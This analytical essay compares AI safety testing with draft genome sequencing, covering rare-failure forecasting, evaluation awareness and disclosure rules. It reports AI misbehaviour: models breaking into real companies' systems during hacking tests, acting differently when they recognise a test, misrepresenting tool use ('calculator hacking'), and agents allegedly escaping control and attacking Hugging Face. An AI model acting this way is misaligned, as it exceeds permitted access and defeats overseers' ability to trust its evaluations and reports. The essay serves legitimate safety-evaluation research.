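Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the newer models were aware of being evaluated. If the models have just become better at spotting tests, their scores are weak evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Repeating the same test can't show which explanation is right. In 2025 METR had suggested measuring directly whether a model can tell tests from real use, ideally after training it to do this well. If the model still couldn't tell them apart, its other results would be much easier to believe.

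Nine in 43 is about one run in five, but it isn't the rate at which Mythos 5 would misbehave for ordinary users, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were switched off. A model can also look worse than it is if it believes a test is a simulation, since it may then do things it wouldn't do if it knew the systems were real. In four other incidents, Anthropic's models got into real companies' systems during hacking tests after being told that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

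### Were the claims overstated?

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from misaligned models was low in October 2025, in early 2026 and again in October 2026. As far as the best-informed outsiders can tell, Anthropic did not overstate that conclusion, but it did overstate how strongly its tests supported it. Some individual claims were wrong, which is a different problem from being true but vague, or from losing a qualification when somebody repeated them.

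Anthropic's first count of the break-ins was too low. On 30 July 2026 it reported three incidents, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search that selected those transcripts had missed some. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. Nobody had noticed the omission until then, just as a stretch of DNA can go unnoticed when an assembly program merges it with its neighbour.

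Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the correction along with the results of a much wider search. Anthropic ran a simple scan for signs of internet access on about 481 million transcripts, then had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". This is a much better claim than the first, and Anthropic gives enough detail to show its limits, which the 481 million figure alone would not. Claude reviewed only about 2 percent of the transcripts, so the scan could have missed an incident that left no recognisable web address. The phrase about severity also allows for milder cases.

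In 2025, OpenAI said its models' hacking abilities were not dangerous because the models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level challenges. One of its systems, Deep Research, solved 70 percent of them without using the internet. The claim was true if "sufficiently" meant 90 percent, but OpenAI gave no number, so the claim was too vague for any score short of 100 percent to disprove. Anthropic's statement that it had "found no evidence" of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6 is better, because Anthropic lists in the same sentence where it looked: simulated scenarios, interpretability research, monitoring of the model in use, and outside testing.

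Qualifications can also disappear between one report and the next. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that a biology test called LAB-Bench was saturated and that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic didn't repeat this warning in its report on Claude 4, and said only that the models were below the threshold on the test. Similarly, a company could accurately quote METR as agreeing in October 2026 that the risk was low, but leave out METR's main reason, which was that the models weren't capable enough yet.

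People also repeat alarming results without their qualifications. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* finds that many results from tests of whether models will deceive or work against people have reached the public without their limitations. In one well-known experiment, models had access to a fictional user's emails. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, dismissed such tests as flawed and "effectively designed to grab headlines". He has a point, because a model's behaviour in a contrived story may not carry over to an ordinary office. But the same objection applies when a model behaves well in a contrived story, and companies rely on many such results when they say that a model is safe.

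## Where does the comparison with a genome hold, and where does it fail?

An AI company with a partly tested model is in much the same position as the Human Genome Project in June 2000. In both cases, incomplete results are useful. Geneticists found disease genes with the draft, and METR could judge the risk from Anthropic's models to be low although nobody had tested everything the models could do. The missing parts also tend to be the hard ones, such as repeats in a genome, rare concepts in an autoencoder, or long tasks with many tools in a safety evaluation. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that even when a model passes nearly every question in a test, its failures follow systematic patterns rather than being evenly spread. In both fields, a rival's announcement also gives a group reason to hurry its own.

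A half-finished map of the seabed would share most of these features, though. Mardis and colleagues thought genome work differed from the rest of biology in "its potential for completion", because a complete sequence makes an organism's hereditary content finite. By 2002 several bacterial genomes were complete in the strict sense that each was a single sequence with no ambiguities. It is much less clear that anyone could finish testing an AI model.

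### The missing total

Geneticists can accurately estimate the length of a genome without sequencing all of it. In 2001 the Human Genome Project used an estimate of 3.2 billion bases, which was about 3 percent too high.

Nobody has such a figure for what a model might do. Counting the possible inputs doesn't help, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Researchers could test the small network that does clock arithmetic on every possible input, but they can't do that with a language model. Safety teams also care about kinds of behaviour, and the number of kinds depends on how finely someone sorts them, so lying about finished work could count as one kind or as fifty.

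Researchers can sometimes estimate what share of something they have covered without knowing its total size. The Human Genome Project did this by searching its draft for random reads. Testers can do something similar if they have a random sample of what people will ask a model, but this estimates the share of use they have covered, not the share of all possible behaviours.

### What a clean test can rule out

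Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent. It gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Set this to 5 percent and solve for *p*, and the answer is very close to

*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were any higher, a clean test would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so 3/*n* is the 95 percent upper bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have had no complications so far and are tempted to report a rate of zero. It works for *n* above 30. Regulators want drug companies to use it too, for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

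| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

A thousand runs without a failure are compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures in ten million uses. The upper bound is the highest failure rate that the test hasn't excluded, so it can make a harmless drug or model look riskier than it is.

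The bound is also easy to get wrong. If the grader notices only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The trials also have to be independent, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that they aren't in long conversations or for agents, where each step depends on earlier ones through memory or tools. A thousand steps of one long task therefore can't be counted as a thousand trials. Above all, the bound applies only to uses that resemble the test. Testing a model on a thousand polite chemistry questions gives almost no evidence of how it will respond to someone who spends a weekend trying to trick it.

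### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make a test resemble real use by building it from past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The rate of misbehaviour in the sample is the forecast for the released model, and OpenAI can check it against real conversations after release.

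Across three releases, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. For the categories of misbehaviour that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the replays correctly predicted the direction of changes of at least 1.5 times in 92 percent of cases. The difficult prompts did so in 54 percent, barely better than chance.

The results for GPT-5.4 were more mixed. Williams and colleagues had fixed these forecasts before looking at the outcome, and overall they were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2. Most of the large errors seem to come from differences between the simulation and the real system, which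 engineers can probably reduce.

I would still count this as the closest thing evaluation has to a genome's length.

Simulating deployment replaces an unknown list of behaviours with the conversations a company expects, which it can count and cover more fully with more computing. But the method can't cover rare events. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a million replays, and a popular model would reach ten million conversations quickly.

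### Forecasting rare behaviour

Several groups have tried to estimate the rates of events too rare to appear in an ordinary test. A model's answers to the same request vary, so a request it refuses once has some small probability of getting a harmful answer another time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this probability for every request in a test and uses the highest values to work out how the maximum grows as the number of requests increases.

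Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 draws a harmful answer with probability e^(−16), about one in nine million, and the most dangerous in 10,000 does so with probability e^(−8), about one in 3,000. The exponent has halved with a hundredfold increase in requests. If this pattern continues, the most dangerous request in a million will draw a harmful answer with probability e^(−4), about one in 55. The trend suggests that some user will get a harmful answer even though nobody saw one in the test.

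Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is good for a hundredfold extrapolation, though a factor of ten is a wide margin when deciding whether to release a system. They extrapolated at most a thousandfold, but real use can be millions of times larger than a test. They also assumed that users' requests come from the same source as the test requests, which no longer holds if an attacker changes tactics.

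In most of their experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword because this takes little computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to cover harmful answers in general. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its activations, collect answers from that version, and correct for the difference. If the unsafe version gives an answer a thousand times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

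They also showed how misleading a single try can be. When they put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and took its most likely answer each time, they got a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 tries per request, they had at least one harmful reply to 74 percent. Small changes of wording mattered even more. A tester who tried only the original wording of one request about spreading xenophobia would have recorded the model as very safe, but a plain rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28 percent.

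Any such probability depends on which prompts the testers draw from. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make that source explicit by generating prompts from a random process that anyone can reproduce. They then estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. If a tenth of prompts produce a long answer, a tenth of those a very long one, and a tenth of those an endless one, then an endless answer has a probability of one in 1,000, and each stage is common enough to measure. The method lets them compare models on equal terms, but they warn that their figures don't estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use.

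### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

All these forecasts require someone to name the behaviour first. For kinds that nobody has named, there is an estimate that Alan Turing and Irving Good worked on at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

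Suppose testers collect 200 failures at random. They find 120 invented facts, 50 false claims to have finished a task, 24 made-up sources, and six other failures, each of a different kind. Six kinds have appeared once, so an estimated 6/200, or about 3 percent, of future failures will be of a kind not yet on the list.

It works because kinds seen once are nearly as rare as kinds not seen at all. A kind with probability *p* goes unseen in *n* observations with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so unseen kinds have an expected total probability of

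the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* over all kinds

A kind with probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* draws with probability *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). Summing these probabilities over all kinds and dividing by *n* gives almost the same sum. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many kinds there are.

Geneticists also use the method to help decide how many more genomes to sequence, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) describes. The list of variants across all human beings is open-ended, which makes it a better model for safety evaluation than a single genome, which has a fixed length.

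However, the estimate depends on how the testers sort the failures. If they put their six odd failures together under "other", no kind has appeared just once and the estimate falls to zero. If they divide the invented facts by subject and 40 subjects appear once, it rises to 46/200, or 23 percent. The estimate also treats all failures alike. The unseen 3 percent could be more made-up sources under another name, or it could include a failure that kills people. Missing bases aren't equally important either, but no single missing base in a reference sequence could cause a catastrophe.

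Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a refined version to what models know. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems and checked the names against sources such as Wikipedia. ChatGPT-4o named 702 of an estimated 1,189 theorems that it knew, or 59 percent. The share ranged from 19 to 84 percent across the models. When they also counted lemmas, laws and similar results, ChatGPT-4o's share fell to 40 percent.

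Some of the totals are hard to believe. Li and colleagues estimate that Claude 3.7 Sonnet knew 201 theorems and that a far smaller Llama model knew 1,331. The method probably measures what one prompt can draw out of a model, which is less than what the model knows. A safety team listing a model's harmful abilities would have the same problem, and it would have no reference like Wikipedia to check its list against.

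### Reacting to examination

A stretch of DNA doesn't behave better because someone is sequencing it. A model may, if it recognises the test.

Replayed conversations address this problem well for ordinary use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests. It labeled as tests 5.4 percent of the real conversations, 5.1 percent of the replayed ones and at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations. But a replay can only show what a model does in situations that already occur. To find out whether a model would sabotage its developer, testers usually have to invent a situation. In such tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded in 62 to 76 percent of runs, compared with 0.12 percent of real conversations.

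This is less of a problem for interpretability, because a model has no obvious way to detect that someone is recording its activations. That could change if a developer trained a model to produce favorable results on an interpretability tool.

### Frequent replacement

The human reference genome GRCh38 came out in 2013 and hospitals still use it, so a geneticist who finds an error in it helps its users for years. OpenAI released four models in its GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. By the time anyone has examined a model thoroughly, the company may have replaced it.

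Results from older models are still useful, because successive models are often alike. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so simply assuming no change predicted its behavior well. That assumption works badly when a model misbehaves in a new way. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and figures for the previous model could not have predicted it. OpenAI's automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release, but Williams and colleagues established this afterwards, and the fault was fairly common.

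A genome release stays the same until the next one, but a company can change a model's behaviour without renaming it, so the name doesn't fully identify what people are using. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. Changes to the company's standing instructions may explain part of this.

### Private data

Outsiders could check the Human Genome Project's figures against its public data. AI companies keep their users' conversations private, as they should, and most leading companies don't publish their models' parameters. Celera restricted its data too, but biologists also had a public sequence.

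Public conversations can fill some of the gap. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used recent OpenAI models to replay about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. On average, the resulting rates of misbehaviour were within roughly a factor of three of the real ones, which is surprisingly good for old data in which two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with agents than for the rest.

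Outsiders could use this method today, but they couldn't have measured its accuracy. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, could do so because they had private figures to compare its results with. Other companies could publish the same comparison without releasing any conversations.

### Reading and understanding

In 2012 ENCODE, a large project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, reported biochemical functions for 80 percent of the sequence. The figure surprised many people because protein-coding genes take up very little of the genome, and biologists had long thought that most of the rest was junk. ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it took part in at least one listed biochemical event, such as being copied into RNA, in at least one type of cell.

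Dan Graur and colleagues replied in 2013 with a furious paper, *On the Immortality of Television Sets*. They argued that an effect counts as a function only if natural selection preserves it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. If a stretch of DNA matters, mutations in it tend to harm their carriers and die out, so it changes more slowly than useless DNA does. By this test, less than 10 percent of the genome was functional. ENCODE's figure would mean that another 70 percent had functions that no mutation could damage.

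Graur and colleagues had the better argument about the word "functional", which most readers took to mean that the DNA does something useful. But their test can miss functions that are recent or that selection preserves only weakly, and ENCODE's catalogue was valuable whatever its contents were called. Ewan Birney, who coordinated the analysis, wrote at the time that a stricter definition would give about 20 percent. People who largely agreed about the sequence therefore called 80, 20 or less than 10 percent of it functional, depending on their definition.

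A similar dispute could easily arise over neural networks. A description of when a neuron is active resembles ENCODE's evidence because it shows that something happens there, but not that the network needs it. In 2013 the biologist Sean Eddy suggested putting random DNA into cells to see how much of it ENCODE's methods would call functional. Méloux and colleagues' advice to try interpretability methods on untrained networks follows the same reasoning.

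Biologists are still far from understanding the genome, and even a complete list of its parts wouldn't explain how it works. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI*, the biologist Wendy Bickmore says that "we don't know where all the enhancers are in the genome". Enhancers are stretches of DNA that help to switch genes on. There may be millions of them, each gene may respond to many, and the proteins that bind to them can have opposite effects in different cell types.

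Researchers who study networks can remove any part of a model, run it again on exactly the same input, and put the part back, thousands of times a day. This is a large advantage, because nobody can do that to a person. Tigges and colleagues did this kind of experiment when they replaced neurons' activity with activity simulated from descriptions of those neurons. Such a test gives much stronger evidence of a neuron's function than a record of when the neuron is active.

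### Interpretability and evaluation

The comparison works fairly well for interpretability. Researchers can choose a total that anyone with the model can count, such as its neurons or its loss on a stated collection of text, and report how much of it their descriptions account for. Others can repeat the measurement on the same version of the model. But the percentage depends on what counts as "explained", and changing that definition could move it as far as the definition of "functional" moved ENCODE's. ENCODE is a closer parallel than the Human Genome Project because a network is readable from the start. Ho accepted the comparison with the Human Genome Project, but he was thinking of reading a network and then editing it.

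For evaluation, the comparison holds for common failures in ordinary use. A company can sample real conversations, forecast how often a failure will occur and check the forecast within weeks, which is quicker and more direct than the checks available to most genome projects. The comparison fails for rare and severe failures, especially those that an attacker or a new ability would cause, because there is neither a total nor a random sample to estimate from. A model could behave well in 99.999 percent of conversations and still be too dangerous to release, so no percentage of this kind can support a claim that a model won't cause a catastrophe. Companies can still record the gaps they know about, as geneticists do, without knowing the total.

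## What would a genome-style statement of coverage look like for an AI system?

AI companies already have to record some of the gaps in their safety testing. The rules differ in how much they require, and regulators often see far more than the public does.

### Describing a test properly

STREAM is a voluntary checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society. Under the checklist, a company should report the exact version of the model, the number of questions, the safeguards active during the test, how it elicited the model's abilities, the number of runs and human experts' scores. It should state what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and what evidence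 would have changed its conclusion. It should also say how long its staff had to consider the results before release and whether they disagreed.

These details let a reader judge how hard the company looked for dangerous abilities. But no criterion covers abilities the company had no test for, so a company could score well by fully describing one narrow test. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM grades the reporting, not the tests.

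*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports predate STREAM, so the scores are a baseline, not a test of compliance. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

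The companies had different strengths. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, which leaves 23 to meet. Of these, 16 had each been partly or fully met by at least one company. No company had met the other seven, which include giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full, and saying what result would have changed the conclusion. The three researchers also helped to write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades.

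A missing detail can change how a result looks. DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its chart showed a model somewhat better than its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. The comparison with experts isn't exact, because one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, but it is much more alarming than DeepMind's chart.

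### What European regulators see

Companies that sell general-purpose AI in the European Union can show they meet the AI Act's requirements by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For the models that pose the greatest risks, a company that signs the code must send the EU's AI Office a report before putting the model on the market.

In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions its reasons would no longer hold. It must set out its uncertainties about how people will use the model and the limits of its safeguards. If no independent evaluator took part, it must justify that. Every update needs a version number, a date and a list of changes, and the company must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

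The company must also include at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random sampling is a good idea because it prevents the company from picking flattering examples, which is also why the Human Genome Project searched its draft for random reads. But five is a very small sample. If the grader had marked one answer in ten wrongly, five random samples would contain no mistake 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). The AI Office can ask for more, and with 29 samples the chance of missing the problem falls below 5 percent.

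All of this goes to the AI Office, almost without redactions. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well companies comply. They can only compare the code with what companies choose to publish, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) does for the elicitation methods of eight companies.

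The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules only since 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), which shows that it has started checking but not what it has found.

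### California and companies' own promises

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires more public disclosure. According to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2025), before releasing a new or substantially changed model, a developer must publish its intended uses, any restrictions on its use, the results of its risk assessments and the role outsiders played in them. The blog's list doesn't include a statement of which abilities the developer didn't test.

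Large developers also send the state a risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose in writing, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The state's anonymised reports and annual reviews don't start until January 2027, as the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes, so the evidence of compliance so far comes mostly from outsiders.

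The part of the law closest to a genome project's practice requires large developers to choose their own safety rules, publish them in a framework, and then follow them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists four categories of risk: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In May 2026, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three tiers for every category.

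Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then published no tiers for its next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older framework and rated Astra "critical" for hacking. A watchdog called the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control, and accuses OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" that it complied, and that its new framework explains how its existing practices fit the regulations.

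Whoever is right about the law, anyone could check the promise, because OpenAI had fixed the total in advance at four categories. It published tiers for none of them. The Human Genome Project similarly fixed its total when it declared the euchromatin to be its target. Four broad categories are a much cruder total than 2.9 billion bases, but a reader can still see which ones are missing.

Sometimes a company knows a total but doesn't publish it. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". If the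 allegations are correct, the state is asking for a list that OpenAI could write today, unlike a list of everything a model might do.

### Safety cases

Engineers who build nuclear plants or railway signals often write a safety case, an argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In some versions, they also list each doubt that could defeat the argument and mark it as answered or open. Like the tags that genome laboratories used from 2001, an open doubt stays attached to the claim it weakens.

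AI companies have started to write in this form. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report numbers its claims and lists its limitations. Reviewers can start with those limitations, though listing them doesn't resolve them. European companies must state when their reasons would stop holding, which should produce much the same list, though mainly for regulators.

### A statement in seven fields

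A company could put most of this on one page, beside any claim about how much of a model it has interpreted or tested. The seven fields below are based on the labels and lists geneticists use. They are an illustration, not an existing standard.

1. The total claimed, meaning what any percentage is a percentage of.
2. The share covered, and how the company measured it.
3. The error rate within the covered part.
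4. The known gaps, with a reason for each.
5. What the company did not look for.
6. The version of the model and the date.
7. Who checked the claim, and how freely they could look and publish.

A known gap is something the company tried to cover and couldn't, or put off. Gaps that nobody looked for are harder to list, since people tend to notice a problem only when they run into it. The T2T Consortium could easily have listed the Y chromosome as a known gap in its 2022 genome, because it knew the chromosome was missing. An AI company has no equivalent standard list of parts to check its work against.

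Outsiders can find some omissions by comparing a company's documents with one another. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests this for a model specification, the document in which a company describes how it wants a model to behave. If the company's advertisements or evaluations concern a behaviour that the specification doesn't mention, the specification may be incomplete. The Midas Project similarly compared OpenAI's system cards with OpenAI's framework.

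The table shows the completed statement for Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, by Templeton and colleagues, and for OpenAI's biology tests of o3. The o3 column relies on outside reviews of those tests by Stein-Perlman and by Reed and colleagues. Both models are long out of date, but outsiders have had time to examine what the companies published.

| Field | Features in Claude 3 Sonnet | Biology tests of o3 |
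|---|---|---|
| Total claimed | Activity in the model's middle layer on ordinary text | Ability to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats |
| Share covered, and measure | At least 65 percent of the variance; features for about 60 percent of London boroughs | Blank (four tests, but no share) |
| Error rate | Blank | Blank for the virology test |
| Known gaps, with reasons | Rare concepts, which need far more features; probably most features, because finding them all would cost too much | Abilities that better elicitation might bring out |
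| Not looked for | Features in other layers; features that occur only in conversations with Claude | Blank |
| Version and date | Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024 | o3, April 2025 |
| Who checked | Anthropic's own team | OpenAI's own team; SecureBio later ran one test in a harder form |

The interpretability column includes a total and a share, which shows that the 65 percent applies to one layer and not to the whole model. It has no error rate because Templeton and colleagues did not report how many of their features have misleading names. Researchers can now provide better error information, as Tigges and colleagues did when they tested their descriptions of neurons. For a study of attribution graphs, the share could be the quarter of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying.

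The share is the first cell in the evaluation column that can't be filled in, because there is no agreed list of what a novice would need help with. OpenAI ran four tests, but without that list they can't be converted to a percentage. A fifth test would add evidence about the model but still wouldn't give a percentage.

The missing error rate in that column hid a difference between two OpenAI models. OpenAI reported a score of 59 percent on a virology test for both o3 and its predecessor o1, using a multiple-choice version with a single correct answer. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later ran the version it recommends, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44 percent. The scores on the easier version may have been close to the highest it could measure. The tie was misleading, though OpenAI wasn't ignoring SecureBio's recommendation,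 which was published only after OpenAI's report came out.

OpenAI may have written something about what it did not look for, but STREAM has no criterion for this, so Reed and colleagues had no reason to grade it. A standard form would at least make a reviewer ask what the developer did not look for.

A blank cell can mean that the company didn't measure something, that it measured it and won't publish the result, or that nobody knows how to measure it. Each reason calls for a different response, so the company should write the reason in the cell. The 2001 genome tags also distinguished between kinds of missing sequence.

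The field for who checked needs to include the terms the checker worked under, as well as a name. In its assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR could publish its overall report without the companies' approval, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could leave the project without any announcement at any point before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether other companies started and then left. METR also says that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

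Outside evaluators' access and freedom to publish can vary even within one project. For GPT-5, OpenAI let outside evaluators test early versions and a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish that work, but could publish freely about tests they ran independently on the released model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

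### Would a label excuse early release?

A draft genome could do little direct harm, because a biologist who relied on a mistake in it usually lost time. When a company releases a partly tested model, millions of people use it, and the untested part may contain a failure that hurts someone. If "draft" became as respectable a label for models as it was for genomes, a company might use it to justify an early release.

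Companies already release models after incomplete testing, and a statement of the gaps would tell users about it. But admitting that you haven't tested something dangerous is embarrassing at present, which gives a company a reason to test it. A routine form could reduce that embarrassment, and with it the reason to test.

The better answer is to drop the word "draft" and make each gap limit what the company does. A company that hasn't tested a model on tasks lasting more than a day could decline to offer it for such tasks. The European Commission's code already goes some way towards this, since a company must not proceed unless it has judged the risk acceptable, and must state the conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold. The list of known gaps withstands this objection if it affects how the model is released; otherwise it is closer to a disclaimer.

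### Gaming the score

Any single grade would become a target for companies. Just as an assembly program can inflate a genome's N50, an AI company could raise the share it reports as covered by choosing a total that is easy to cover or by running many tests of the same thing. It could also improve its STREAM score by describing its weakest test in detail. This can happen without anyone cheating, because staff under pressure will spend their time on whatever the grade counts.

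The seven fields should therefore stay separate, as the scores do in the Earth BioGenome Project's code, with no overall letter or number. An AI company could still pick a flattering total, but that is harder if it has to name the total before testing. SB 53 helps because a company that writes its list of risks into its framework has to stick to that list until it openly changes the framework. A company can answer the objection by fixing the total in advance and giving the measure next to the share.

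A company could respond by promising less. OpenAI would have had no missing tiers if it had never promised any, and the law lets companies choose their own rules. To prevent this, regulators would have to set a minimum list of risks. The European code lists risks that every company must consider, in addition to any it finds itself.

### Helping attackers

A list of gaps in a model's safety testing might help attackers, especially if it concerned safeguards, whereas nobody can use a list of gaps in the human genome as a weapon. If a company wrote that it had never tested whether its filters work on long conversations in Swahili, an attacker would know to try that next.

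This worry is much weaker for tests of what a model can do. If a company discloses that it hasn't checked whether its model can plan a complicated fraud, a fraudster learns little, because he can ask the model himself. Attackers also find weak safeguards by trial and error without a published list, but a list would save them time, so a company has a fair reason to keep some entries vague.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company omit the sensitive details from its report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. To publish an example question, a company might need to remove only the name of a pathogen. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 described a private test with 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to plan or only to remember facts. Publishing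 one censored question would have made this much clearer while giving an attacker very little useful information.

The public version of the known gaps could then list only "one language group, details with the AI Office". Readers would know that something was missing and who had seen the details. The field for who checked would matter more, because readers would have to trust that person about what was withheld.

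### Companies grading themselves

AI companies grade their own work, as genome laboratories did, but have stronger reasons to be lenient. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that the problem goes beyond self-grading because the companies also write the standards.

One example is the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. It was OpenAI's first model with a "High" rating for hacking, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own rules therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work alone for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. It said this was what the rule intended but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI didn't inflate the rating, since "High" indicates greater risk,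 but it was interpreting its own rule about what the rating required.

California's legislature seems to have accepted part of this problem. *California SB 53* (2025) states that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Someone still has to notice when a company hasn't taken that care.

An outside check makes exaggeration riskier, though it can't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Publishing the underlying data would help more, but AI companies can rarely do so. The field naming the checker is the one to keep, and it should also state plainly what the checker saw and who could change the text. If nobody outside the company checked, the company should say so.

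### A percentage of what?

The last objection is the hardest to answer. A company that reports "95 percent of planned tests completed" states precisely how much of its own plan it has finished, but many readers will take the figure as a measure of safety. The unfinished 5 percent may matter more than the rest, and the plan may leave out the worst danger.

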